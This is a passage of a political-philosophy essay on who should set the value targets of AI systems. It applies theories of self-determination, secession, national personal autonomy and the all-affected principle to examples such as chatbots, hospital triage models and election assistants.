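Neither account makes a people's right to decide depend on its members thinking alike, though this evidence would count against a view that did. For Kant and Waldron, neighbours need common institutions because they quarrel, so disagreement is part of the case for deciding together. A group whose members all wanted the same rules would have little need for a procedure to choose them. Margalit and Raz do require encompassing groups to share a culture, but people who vote for opposing parties can still share a language, schooling and ceremonies.

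Agreement between two groups does not entitle one of them to decide for the other. If Miller is right that Norwegians and Swedes had much the same values in 1905, a value target written in Stockholm might have suited most Norwegians, but they could still have objected that they had no say in it. Similarly, if a company fitted its model to a survey of Danes and the model reproduced the average answer perfectly, the company would have predicted what Danes think, but Danes would not have decided anything. They might also have decided on something other than the average answer after a debate or after hearing from the minority.

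The evidence shows that a developer cannot assume that users hold their country's typical view, that a minister's description of the nation's values matches what residents believe, or that dividing a country into its peoples will give each people a set of values that its members accept. When its members disagree, a people can still adopt a common rule for the AI systems they have to share, and it could leave other matters to each user.

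Disagreement is more dangerous when it follows group lines. Desmet and his co-authors found that civil conflict is more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlap more. If 60% of a country belongs to one group and its members mostly want one rule about religious instruction in schools, while the other 40% mostly want the opposite, the same people will lose every vote on it. An average over the whole population would hide this, as would a low between-group share of variation across hundreds of other questions. Before a country adopts one value target for its schools, it would be worth checking how the groups differ on the questions the system will have to answer.

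## Groups formed by their members' choice

On the plebiscitary account of peoples, a group qualifies as a people because its members choose to govern themselves together and are able to do so. They need not share a culture or a history of cooperation, nor must they have suffered an injustice, which is a condition of remedial theories such as Buchanan's. A minority that loses every vote on religious instruction and wants to make its own rules would therefore often be entitled to leave the electorate.

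This would allow some unusual units for AI. The users of a popular chatbot have too little in common to be an encompassing group, but they could set the chatbot's value target if most of them wanted to and were able to organise themselves. The woman with a Sámi mother and a Kurdish father could join either people's project, or one run by vegetarians. Most disagreement about values is within countries, so people who join a group because they agree with it may find it easier to write common rules.

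### Consent, autonomy and capacity

Philosophers developed the account to explain when a region may secede. The philosopher Harry Beran bases it on consent:

1. Every adult has a right of personal self-determination, which includes the freedom to associate with willing partners.
2. A state is an association, and its only enforceable moral claims on people are those to which they have freely consented.
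3. Borders are therefore just only if they reflect people's willingness to live together.
4. Individuals cannot each take a piece of the state with them, so people have to exercise the right in groups that live close together.
5. A state should let such a group leave if most of its members want to and if leaving is morally and practically possible.

Webb (2006) objects in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* that not every duty comes from consent. A parent cannot end her obligations to her child by withdrawing her consent, and a doctor owes care to a patient because the patient is vulnerable. Duties to a state may also not depend on consent.

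The political scientist Daniel Philpott argues from autonomy instead:

1. People should be able to direct their own lives.
2. Political decisions shape those lives, so autonomy includes a share in making them.
3. A person has a larger share, and representatives closer to her concerns, in a smaller group that governs itself.
4. A group therefore has a claim to govern itself if most of its members want to, provided that it remains as liberal and democratic as the state it leaves and protects its own minorities.

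The third step is doubtful. A smaller electorate gives each vote more weight, but its government may control less of what matters to the voter. A thousand people who tune their own small model have a large say over that model but none over the one their hospital uses.

The American philosopher Christopher Wellman relies on a group's capacity to do what states do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Webb between them supply the steps:

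1. A state coerces people who never agreed to it, so it owes them a justification.
2. The only adequate justification is that it performs necessary functions, such as protecting basic rights and keeping order.
3. Its claim to territory therefore extends only as far as those functions require.
4. If a region could perform them alone, and the rest of the state could manage without the region, the state does not need the region.
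5. Self-determination is valuable in itself. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with annexing or colonising people while treating them well.
6. The region may therefore leave if a majority there votes to do so.

Wellman compares the state to a parent, whose authority ends once the child can manage alone. Webb finds the fifth step circular, because annexation seems wrong only to someone who already values self-determination. The encyclopedia bases this step on each individual's freedom of association, but Webb reads Wellman as treating self-determination as basic, because the need to prevent harm can override both consent and free association.

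For AI, Wellman's test would require a group to have people who can write rules, adapt a model and check that the model follows the rules. Many groups would fail this test. A group's departure would usually not harm those who remain, because copying a model takes nothing from them. But if half of the Amis speakers withdrew their recordings to train a separate model, both halves might have too little audio.

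It is also unclear what a group could demand from others. *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession* (Weltman, 2018) analyses a right to secede as a group's powers to oblige others not to obstruct its new state, to treat it as they must treat any state, and not to annex it. The equivalent for AI would oblige a developer to let the group adapt its model, platforms to accept the adapted version on equal terms, and the developer not to overwrite that version with the next update. Freedom of association does not obviously support such demands, because it requires willing partners and the developer may be unwilling.

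### Who votes, and where

Jennings's complaint that somebody must first decide who the people are is an obvious problem for a theory based on voting. Beran replies that the separatists can name any area they like, as long as any area inside it may then vote on leaving too. Under this rule, when a smaller community and a larger one disagree, the smaller one prevails.

Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 voters want to secede, so the town secedes and 600 people get what they want. One neighbourhood of 300 voters includes 200 who opposed secession, and it votes to rejoin. Now 500 people in the rest of the town and 200 in the neighbourhood have what they want, for a total of 700. Further votes can raise the number again.

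Switzerland used a similar procedure to create the canton of Jura. In 1974 the Jura districts of the canton of Bern voted by 36,802 to 34,057 to form their own canton. Three southern districts then voted to stay with Bern, and communes along the new border could also vote. The town of Moutier stayed with Bern at the time, voted to join Jura in 2021, and moved on 1 January 2026. The process took half a century, but it let many people correct a result that a single vote would have imposed on them. Voters did not choose the voting areas, which were existing districts and communes, and Bern's constitution set the order of the votes.

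Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, side with Jennings for this reason. They think that separatists often choose the boundary with a nation in mind and then defend the vote by appealing to free association. Their test case is Tabarnia, a region covering Barcelona, its surroundings and Tarragona. Catalans who opposed independence invented it and claimed that it had the right to leave Catalonia, using the separatists' arguments about democracy and unfair taxes. Under Beran's rule, Tabarnia should get its vote. A separatist who refuses to allow that vote has assumed that Catalans as a nation are the proper electorate, and so has returned to the cultural account.

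AI lets people avoid part of this problem, since a group that sets a value target can consist of whoever signs up. But someone has to write the first rules people sign up to, and members may turn applicants away. If every suitable group rejects someone, that person is no better off than the 93 people the Sámi Parliament in Finland did not accept.

### Outvoted neighbours and threats to leave

Some people will be on the losing side however small the areas become, as 300 people still are in the example of the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of dual citizenship or compensation for people who oppose a secession. Dual citizenship would be easy to imitate in software, since members who dislike a group's new rules could keep using the old version, at least on their own devices.

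Another objection is that rich regions could leave to avoid paying for poor ones. Catalonia, for example, is one of Spain's wealthiest regions. Wellman answers that rich people divorce poorer spouses all the time, and that the inequality affects the terms of the divorce but not the right to it. However, no court could make Catalonia pay the way a divorce court can make a former husband pay. *Secession and Political Capacity* notes that Beran and the philosopher David Gauthier both demand terms that are fairer than just ensuring the remaining state can function. An AI project could face this problem if the members who pay for testing left together.

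The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a constitutional right to secede would damage democracy even if nobody used it. A discontented region could threaten to leave whenever it was about to lose a vote, and so gain a veto. Buchanan replies that a constitution can prevent this by making secession difficult, with super-majorities and waiting periods like those in Ethiopia's constitution. A church whose ten million members subscribe to a chatbot could make a similar threat, to withdraw unless the developer changes the defaults for everybody. A waiting period could delay a separate version for the church, but it could not stop members from cancelling their subscriptions, because switching chatbots is much easier than moving a border.

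How much choice a group should have may depend on the risk to other people. The encyclopedia contrasts Norway's peaceful secession from Sweden in 1905 with Croatia's from Yugoslavia, which set off a war. It argues that a majority's wish may be enough to justify a secession like Norway's, but only a grave injustice can justify a dangerous one. By this reasoning, a vote would be enough to decide how a group's chatbot talks about marriage or diet.

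### Enrolling in a nation

People who share a culture often live among people who don't. Around 1900, two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, proposed a way for such groups to govern themselves without seceding. Under national personal autonomy, a Czech in Vienna and a Czech in Prague would belong to the same self-governing national association, while their German neighbours would belong to another. Renner modelled this on religion, where Catholics and Protestants had learned to live in the same town under separate churches.

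Vladimir Medem, of the Jewish Labour Bund in the Russian Empire, described in 1904 how such groups could work. Each citizen would choose one national group, and no authority could overrule the choice. Each group would elect assemblies to run its cultural affairs and would either tax its members or receive a share of the state's budget. The state's general laws would still bind everyone. Estonia passed a law of this kind in 1925, and its German and Jewish minorities elected councils that ran their own schools. The Bolsheviks opposed the idea, partly because they thought separate schools would divide workers.

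This scheme combines choice with culture by letting people choose freely, but only among nations. For example, it would assign a value target to Leyla, who comes from Izmir and lives in Berlin, according to the national community she chose. Her parents and brother have enrolled in a Turkish community, but she has enrolled in a Kurdish one out of attachment to her grandmother.

| Leyla's question | Whose value target applies | Why |
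| --- | --- | --- |
| How should she mourn her grandmother? | The Kurdish community's | She enrolled there, and mourning is a cultural matter |
| Can her landlord keep her deposit? | That of residents of Germany | Enrolment does not change the general law |
| How should she and her brother share the care of their parents? | Unsettled | They belong to different communities |
| What should her young son's tutor teach him about Kurdish history? | That of the community in which she enrols him, within German law | He is too young to choose |

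Under the cultural account, Leyla's membership would also depend on whether other Kurds recognise her as one of them. Under the territorial account, the residents' target would apply to all four questions. Enrolment respects her own view of who she is, and the developer doesn't have to guess. Its weakness is that members of a family may enrol in different communities, though they share many of the decisions that culture influences. An assistant that Leyla and her brother both use could present both communities' answers and let the siblings decide.

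Free enrolment was also hard to maintain. In 1905 the Austrian province of Moravia put Czech and German voters on separate registers. Nationalists challenged other people's declarations of nationality, and officials began checking them against evidence such as the language a person spoke. Communities that distribute money or seats have a reason to care who joins.

### Value profiles and alignment packages

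*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, called Community-Defined AI Value Pluralism. Self-organised communities write value profiles, which state their values, rights and duties in a form that software can read. A profile for fair commerce might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Unlike Medem's citizens, users can belong to many communities and choose which profiles are active at any time. Someone could apply a "Scientific Discourse" profile to her news feed and a "Family-Friendly" one to a group chat. If two profiles conflict, the application notifies the user and resolves the conflict by a published procedure.

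Members can contest a profile from within, since they continuously take part in writing and maintaining it. If they fail to change it, they can fork it, which means copying it, changing what they dislike and starting a new community. This makes secession very easy, because both sides keep the original text. The new group still needs enough people to maintain its version. Mayer worries that large, well-funded communities will overshadow small ones and that powerful members will dominate within communities. He also warns of "value-silos" in which people's views harden. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn similarly worry that states would become less pluralistic if belonging to one became like choosing an ideology.

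Every profile must obey meta-rules that draw on human rights, existing law and widely accepted norms, including the protection of minors. Mayer wants broad democratic processes to legitimise these rules and cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment, which asked only Americans. Letting people choose their own profiles postpones the boundary problem, because somebody must still decide who gets a say in the meta-rules, which nobody can opt out of.

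In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that a community should control its value target and not just comment on it, because developers decide which views a model repeats or suppresses, and this power grows as models spread. Asking more people for their opinions doesn't reduce the developers' power. They report that Anthropic adopted only one of the principles from its public experiment in its later models. Hiring more diverse raters may not help much either, because raters under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants.

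They would give specific communities power over specific uses of AI, without setting one value target for all of a community's uses. To show that requirements differ between uses, they contrast an application that advises voters with a video game character. Like Benhabib, they think that members of a culture dispute it among themselves, so a decentralised process has to leave room for disagreement inside each community. Otherwise it would replace a company's single view with a local leader's.

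Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take the idea furthest towards individual choice in *Positive Alignment*. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. They want AI to help people flourish and say that users must be free to choose what the system aims at. A user may want plain obedience or may authorise the system to hold them to their long-term goals. The paper calls the second option "consented guidance" and contrasts it with experts imposing their own idea of a good life.

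They propose polycentric oversight, in which many legitimate centres of authority overlap, so that no one institution controls values. Local groups or professions could form cooperatives that turn their norms into add-ons for a general model, and members could fork the result or leave. Online communities could have councils that set limits for AI agents in their spaces, much as volunteer moderators do on Reddit. Auditors would test whether a model with an add-on follows the values advertised for it. Add-ons would also be sold in a market, where a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity.

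Members of the cooperative deliberate and vote on its rules, while the parent in the market accepts or rejects rules that the charity wrote. If she switches to another package, she makes a choice but takes no part in collective self-determination. Developers may limit both individual choice and collective self-determination. Laukkonen and colleagues report that after OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people in several countries, it adopted some of their proposals but declined others, such as tailored political content, because of the risks.

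### The single user

Beran wants as many people as possible to live in associations they want to belong to, and smaller units serve that aim better. He stops at small communities only because a state needs territory. Since software needs none, his argument, if it applies to AI at all, leads to a separate set of target values for each user. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn note that radical libertarians already go from small communities to individuals in the case of states, and treat the remaining difficulties as technical.

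Other versions of the account don't give individuals a right to secede. Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, separates theories in which the right to secede reduces to the rights of individuals, such as Beran's, from theories in which only a group can hold it, such as the one Wellman developed with Andrew Altman. On the second kind of theory, a person who adjusts her own chatbot may be exercising an important freedom, but she does not count as a people.

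That seems right, because collective self-determination concerns common affairs. If every user has her own value target, everybody is satisfied only because nobody has to share anything. This is fine for much of what people ask chatbots. Leyla's neighbours have no stake in how her chatbot talks to her about grief. But she can't have a private version of the triage system that decides whether she or a neighbour sees a doctor first. And one Amis speaker with a perfectly tuned model can't keep the language alive, because that takes other speakers and probably a school.

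Groups also shape most individual choices. Few people will write a value profile from scratch, so most will choose among those that communities, charities and companies offer, and many will keep the default. Groups would still have to decide the defaults, the limits on what users can change, and the rules of shared systems. Individual choice does reduce how much groups have to decide, and so how often a majority imposes its view on people who could have chosen for themselves.

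### Children and people who cannot leave

A theory based on adults' choices offers little guidance about children. Leyla's son did not enrol in the Kurdish community, and a child whose parents buy the homeschooling package has not consented to its values. As Webb points out, parents owe their child an upbringing that serves the child's interests, so their authority to choose the tutor's values cannot rest only on their own freedom of association.

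In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, argued that the court should have asked the children, who might want to become pianists or astronauts. An AI tutor could raise the same conflict every day, for example when a 14-year-old asks about evolution and her parents' profile bars the tutor from answering. Wellman's comparison of the state to a parent suggests a compromise, since parents have more authority over a five-year-old than over a sixteen-year-old. Parents could choose most of a young child's settings and fewer as the child grows up. The meta-rules would have to guarantee some things at every age, such as help for a child who reports abuse. Mayer's meta-rules protect minors, but he does not say at what age a child may choose her own profiles.

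Many adults cannot leave either. David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language does not consent to his government by staying in the country. A prisoner cannot choose the system that assesses him for parole, and a warehouse worker who needs her job cannot refuse the system that sets her shifts. A woman whose husband manages her phone may be unable to switch from a profile that hides information about divorce, even if the settings menu offers dozens of others.

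Mayer departs from the choice model for policing because residents cannot opt out of their police department's software. He would instead require the department to publish its priorities in a standard form, for example a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Outsiders could then test whether a system follows those priorities before the department buys it. Publication would help residents object to the weights, but it would not give them a vote on what the weights should be.

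## Everyone affected by the system

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A resident who dislikes the weights in her police department's software cannot opt out of it, and she may share little with her neighbours beyond a postcode, but under this principle she has a claim because the software affects her. The collective is then a demos drawn for each AI system, or even for each decision about a system, rather than a people that already existed. Its members may share no culture, country or wish to associate.

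### Two principles of inclusion

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the principle to the Roman private law maxim that all must approve what touches all. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, collects modern versions. The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Archon Fung later extended the principle to any organisation whose actions regularly or deeply affect people's interests, which would include a large AI company.

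Stilz gives a more exact definition in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*. A decision affects a person if it has a causal impact, perhaps a sufficiently important one, on her interests. Everyone it affects should have a right to participate in a procedure that governs the decision, by voting or through some other direct influence. Stilz insists on participation because a benevolent monarch could consider his subjects' interests and hear their pleas while leaving them no power.

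Her definition does not say whether votes must be equal. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to participate comes from having interests at stake, it is far from obvious that everyone should have the same share. Suppose 500 people with a chronic illness each have 100 times as much at stake in a hospital's triage rule as each of their 40,000 healthy neighbours. With equal votes, the patients hold about 1% of the total. If votes are proportional to stakes, which somebody would first have to estimate, the patients hold 50,000 of 90,000 votes and can decide the matter alone.

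The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Valentini notes in *Who Should Decide?* that a government may subject people in two senses, by threatening them with sanctions or by issuing commands that claim authority over them. The principle usually includes fewer people than the all-affected principle, and sometimes too few. Miller imagines that his local residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings. The association neither binds nor coerces him, but he thinks it should let him take part. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) suggests treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

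### Actual, probable and possible effects

Angell and Huseby (2020) say in *The All Affected Principle* that any full version of the principle must specify which interests count and whether a decision's effect on them has to be actual, probable or only possible. The second choice makes a large difference to the size of the demos.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to rank emergency patients by severity, and the staff are meeting to decide whether to break ties in favour of the young. If only people whom a decision actually affects should have a say in it, older patients should have a say if the staff adopt the new rule, but not if they keep the old one, because then nothing changes for them. So the staff can't know whether to invite older patients until the meeting is over, and inviting them might change the decision.

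The political philosopher Robert Goodin built on this difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whom a decision actually affects depends on which option wins.
2. Which option wins depends on who takes part.
3. Actual effects therefore cannot determine who should take part.
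4. The demos should instead include everyone whom any option on the agenda might affect.
5. But someone also decides what goes on the agenda, and the principle applies to that decision too.
6. A say is therefore due to anyone whom any possible decision, arising from any possible agenda, might possibly affect.

Goodin concludes that there are good grounds for giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". The only limit he finds convincing is to include people who would probably be affected, rather than everyone who possibly could be, and he thinks the demos would still be very large. Since such votes are impractical, he suggests a limited world government that could hear appeals from people affected by foreign states' actions. Failing that, international law could require states to compensate people whose interests they affected without giving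 them a say.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle therefore cannot draw boundaries, which was its purpose. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to save it by counting only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This restriction would help limit the hospital's demos. If Kenyan law forbids the hospital to rank patients by religion, nobody gets a vote merely because it might do so. The restriction would do less to limit the demos of a large AI developer, which can legally change most of what its chatbot says and has users in most countries.

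Koenig-Archibugi accepts Goodin's logic but argues that its results are less expansive than they look, because earlier decisions restrict the agenda of later ones. He traced one child labour policy from the global debate that made the issue a concern for international organisations to a single project in Indian villages, where he interviewed parents. People far from a village may have a claim to take part in the early decisions but not in deciding how the village carries them out.

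AI systems also involve chains of decisions. A developer fixes some rules, a health ministry may fix more, and the hospital settles what remains. If the hospital decides only how to break ties, the people with a claim to take part in that decision are mostly those who might end up in its queue. But the demos for the developer's decisions is still worldwide. The more a developer fixes for everyone, the more people have a claim to a say in what it does.

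### Coercion across borders

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues for a similarly wide demos but bases it on coercion rather than effects. He starts from the idea that personal autonomy requires not being subject to another person's will. Coercion always infringes this independence, even if it leaves someone with plenty of good options, as a generous master might leave a slave. States coerce people by physically stopping them and by threatening to punish them. Democrats hold that this coercion is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part, as free and equal persons, in deciding how the state uses it. Because a border regime coerces foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that the state owes both groups a democratic justification and that its citizens have no right to settle border policy alone.

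An obvious objection is that democracy is self-rule by a particular people, which has to justify its laws only to its own members. Abizadeh replies that no people can choose its own membership democratically, which is known as the boundary problem. He infers that the idea of an inherently bounded demos is incoherent and that the demos is in principle unbounded. His conclusion still allows borders, such as the one between Ontario and Manitoba, which people cross freely and federal institutions control jointly.

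Abizadeh's argument applies most directly to systems that governments use on outsiders. Suppose Canada sorts visa applications with a model that treats unmarried applicants from Accra as likely to overstay. Under the territorial account, residents of Canada would set the model's values. His argument gives the applicants a claim to help set them too.

*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* objects that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely, which would probably exclude most visa applicants. Goodin observed that states now criminalise acts such as terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, so even the all-subjected principle might include nearly everyone. Miller's reply is similar to the paper's objection. He thinks subjection supports a right to vote when it shapes a person's life by opening some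 options and closing others. This test rules out people whom a foreign law would punish only for crimes they will never commit. It may not rule out an applicant who has spent years trying to join her husband in Toronto.

A chatbot's answer about an election doesn't stop or threaten anyone, so it isn't coercive by Abizadeh's definition. Whether AI systems subject people to rule in some other sense is disputed.

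### From one hospital to voters abroad

The demos grows as the hospital's model spreads, and it grows again with a general assistant that answers questions about politics.

| System | Actual effects | Probable effects | Possible effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage model in one Mombasa hospital | Patients whose place in the queue the chosen rule changes | People who live nearby, and hospital staff | Anyone who might fall ill in Mombasa |
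| The same model in 2,000 hospitals | Such patients at every hospital | People who live near any of the hospitals, and their staff | Almost everyone |
| General assistant used before an election abroad | Users whose opinions or votes it changes, and everyone affected if the result changes | Voters and other residents of the country | Almost everyone |

For a system used in one hospital, the principle is fairly easy to apply if only probable effects count. The demos is then close to the one the territorial account would recommend, and the hospital could draw a panel from local residents.

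If the vendor sells the model to 2,000 hospitals and lets each set its own tie-break, each hospital makes a separate decision with a local demos. If the vendor fixes one rule for all of them, there is a single decision, and patients in Mombasa have perhaps one vote in 2,000, even though they never compete with patients in Manila for the same bed. The principle does not determine which arrangement is better, because it only identifies who is affected by a given decision. A vendor could therefore enlarge the demos, and dilute every hospital's share of it, by removing the setting that lets hospitals choose their own tie-break.

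Suppose millions of Brazilians ask a Californian company's assistant about the candidates before an election. Its choice to compare the candidates' records or decline to discuss them affects the people who ask. If its answers change enough votes to decide the election, they also affect Brazilians who have never used it, Paraguayans who trade with Brazil, and anyone with a stake in the Amazon. No one could list these people in advance, because nobody knows whether the answers will change the result. The all-subjected principle would include far fewer people, because the answers bind no one, although a president they helped to elect would bind every Brazilian.

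### Local systems and the will of humanity

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning each powerful system with the will of the people it affects. A system with only local effects, such as a town government, should follow the will of the individuals in its reach, while one that affects all humans, such as the United Nations or an artificial superintelligence, should follow the will of humanity. The paper says it is not advocating such a superintelligence.

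Konya and colleagues define a person's will as her final, deliberate judgments about possible futures, which determine her voluntary actions. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's individual wills, including those that conflict. They represent it as a table, the will matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a wish, a value or an answer to a question. Each entry w records how well an item fits a person's will. If m measures how well the item fits a possible future, then:

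fit of future k with person i = Σ over items j of (w for person i and item j) × (m for item j and future k)

Suppose there are two items, "the sickest go first" and "nobody waits more than four hours". Amina's entries are 0.9 and 0.2, and Joseph's are 0.3 and 0.9. A triage rule that considers only severity has a fit of 1.0 with the first item and 0.3 with the second, while one that also counts waiting time has fits of 0.4 and 1.0. For Amina, the severity rule scores 0.96 and the waiting-time rule scores 0.56. For Joseph, the scores are 0.57 and 1.02. The matrix shows that they disagree, but choosing a rule for the hospital also requires a method for combining the rows, and Konya and colleagues take no firm position on what that method should be.

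In this scheme, choosing a unit means choosing which rows to include. The hospital would use the rows of people it affects, and the general assistant might use all of them. Konya and colleagues do not say whether a possible effect is enough to include someone's row, so Goodin's argument could make many local systems count as global. The case of the 2,000 hospitals is also hard to classify, because the model's reach is global but each ranking matters mainly in one place.

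In practice, people could not fill in the whole table themselves. If every human contributed one item, and everyone then spent a year judging items at ten seconds each without sleeping, they would complete 0.04% of it. Software would have to infer the rest. Konya and colleagues hold that a person's answer reveals her will only if she gives it voluntarily and understands how it may change the future, as a voter does. By that standard, a survey that a developer is free to ignore would not count.

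### Changing what gets decided

Miller thinks the debate concentrates too much on who belongs to the demos, which he calls the constituency. A solution must also settle the domain (where and to whom decisions apply) and the scope (which issues the body may decide). For example, Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services. If the people who decide are not the people affected, changing the domain or the scope may be better than adding voters.

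This correction is useful in the case of the 2,000 hospitals. The vendor could decide only what has to be the same everywhere, such as fixes for software errors, and leave the tie-break to each hospital instead of holding a vote among hundreds of millions of people. Miller similarly suggests that states should mostly stop making laws that reach across borders and rely instead on agreements with one another.

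The developer of the general assistant has no equally easy solution. It could stop discussing Brazilian elections, but that would also affect Brazilians, particularly those who trust few other sources. It could let a Brazilian institution set the rules for election answers. That would reduce what the developer decides, but leave open whether the institution should be the government, an electoral court or a citizens' panel.

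### A new electorate for every rule

If the demos depends on the decision, almost every decision needs a different demos. Dahl asked how a citizen could find the time and energy for so many units of government. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that the problem goes beyond time and energy and makes democratic self-government impossible. People would share different rights and duties with each neighbour, depending on which demoi they had in common. Enforcement would require either a separate agency for each rule or a separate rulebook for each person. Nobody could know in advance which rules applied to them, and citizens could not hold the enforcers to account.

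Software can apply a separate rulebook to each person much more easily than a police force can, so part of this objection is weaker for AI. But a chatbot's rules still have to fit together. Its rules on self-harm mostly affect vulnerable people and their families, those on elections affect voters, and those on hacking affect anyone with a computer. If a different group voted on each, nobody would be responsible for resolving conflicts between the rules, and no group could concede on one rule in return for getting its way on another. A group that made a mistake might not meet again to correct it.

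Someone would also have to decide whom each rule affects. Theuns argues that choosing who makes these judgments raises the boundary problem again. For a chatbot, the developer would probably make them, since it holds the usage records, and so the company would decide who gets a say in its own rules.

Drawing one demos for each system, as Konya and colleagues suggest, and keeping it for several years would make the electorate more stable. It would also give votes to people unaffected by a particular rule and exclude some who are affected, giving up part of the all-affected principle to make self-government possible. Theuns would give up more of that principle. He thinks that democracies gained their legitimacy by replacing autocratic rule, and that everyone subject to a polity should have an equal stake in authorising its laws, even though its boundaries were not set by a vote.

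### Whether a vote gives people control

Defenders of the all-affected principle often say that people govern themselves only if they have a say in what affects them. Stilz doubts that a vote does much to help people govern themselves. At dinner with a large group of friends, you have more control over your meal if you order it yourself than if everyone votes on it. In a global democracy, each person would be one voter among billions and would often lose. Likewise, people would have more control over how formally a chatbot addresses them if each user could change the setting than if the whole world voted on it.

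Patients can't each choose their own place in a triage queue, so they need a common rule. Stilz thinks people govern themselves in such decisions if they value the joint enterprise and accept how it makes decisions, because they can then see even a decision they opposed as partly their own. She would rather her university department hired someone she had voted against than have the dean impose her favourite. People who run a health service together may share this kind of commitment, but the worldwide users of an assistant probably don't. A global vote on the values of Kenya's clinics would give Kenyans no separate say as a group, just as Libyans would have none in Stilz's imaginary case of France annexing Libya.

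Stilz also argues that people often have a right to make decisions that affect others. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman, and her choice affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. In 2016 Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, who outnumbered its students and staff and could have admitted themselves if allowed to vote. And if the Navajo Nation considers teaching in Navajo in its elementary schools, textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere have a stake in the decision, but Stilz thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone. The choice of an AI tutor for those schools would presumably be theirs alone too. So who belongs in the demos depends mostly on a theory of what individuals and groups may decide for themselves, and only a little on the all-affected principle.

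One reply is that everyone affected should decide which groups have such rights. Abizadeh has argued along these lines that the self-determination of separate polities derives from that of a global demos. Stilz answers that if a global majority voted to abolish Navajo self-government, the Navajo would have no reason to accept the result. Her answer is convincing when a right is as clear as this one, but it leaves open who should settle disputes about the limits of a group's rights.

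She also does not claim to have refuted every argument for global votes, and she sets aside the argument that excluding people marks them as inferior even if the decision goes well for them. A Kenyan who learns that a thousand Americans voted on the rules of a chatbot she uses might reasonably object on that ground. However, a separate vote for Kenyans might satisfy her, and that would not require a global electorate.

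### No general answer

Valentini doubts that any single principle can determine who should decide. She separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should conclude. A university teacher does nothing wrong by setting an exam that matters a great deal to her students, and neither does someone who locks his flat, though he coerces an intruder who had no vote on the matter. She sees democracy as a family of institutions that make sense in some circumstances because they promote equality, stability, respect for rights and other values. We should therefore ask what a practice is for and which way of dividing power best serves that purpose.

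Her longest example is her own experience as an Italian living in Britain in 2016, when she could not vote in either the referendum on leaving the European Union or the American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, but she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. She explains that Britain could easily have included people like her, and was changing the terms on which they had moved there. One person's reactions are weak evidence against a principle, and she admits that disappointment may have influenced hers. But her point about changed terms is good, and it applies to AI. A clinic that has reorganised its work around a model has grounds for complaint if the vendor suddenly changes the ranking rule, even if a clinic that never bought the model would suffer more from the change.

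Valentini's approach works well for a hospital, because people broadly agree on what hospitals are for. It would let clinicians decide how to measure severity, which takes training, and give residents a say on whether age should matter. It offers less guidance for a general assistant, which people ask about recipes, contracts, grief and elections. The company that makes the assistant could say that the practice is selling software, so its managers should decide.

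### Weighing interests and counting votes

People who say that AI should serve everyone it affects may mean that someone should weigh all those people's interests, or that all of them should have a vote. Miller holds that affected interests normally create a claim only to due consideration. A hiring committee should assess every candidate fairly but should not invite them to join. In some cases people should also be able to put their views to the decision-makers directly, and in fewer cases they should help make the decision. People who run online scams have a lot at stake in whether a chatbot will write their emails, but that gives them no claim to help set its rules.

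A vote may not protect the people who get one. In Stilz's example, factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and the two countries vote together on emissions. Peru has about 30 million people and Bolivia 10 million, so even if every Bolivian voted for limits, they would need more than 10 million Peruvian votes to win. If most Peruvians care more about jobs, the Bolivians might do better with an international commission that gives them no vote but hears their case and lets them appeal. Small language communities would be in the Bolivians' position in any worldwide vote on an AI system.

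For AI, the all-affected principle gives good support to a duty to weigh everyone's interests, but much weaker support to a universal vote. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to consider the interests of people who have no authority to instruct it. The Brazilian who never uses the assistant is owed that consideration simply because it affects him. The people of Mombasa have a stronger claim to a vote on the tie-break, because they depend on the hospital, cannot each have their own rule, and already share the institutions that run it. The visa applicant's claim is somewhere in between, and how much say she should have depends largely on whether Abizadeh is right about coercion.

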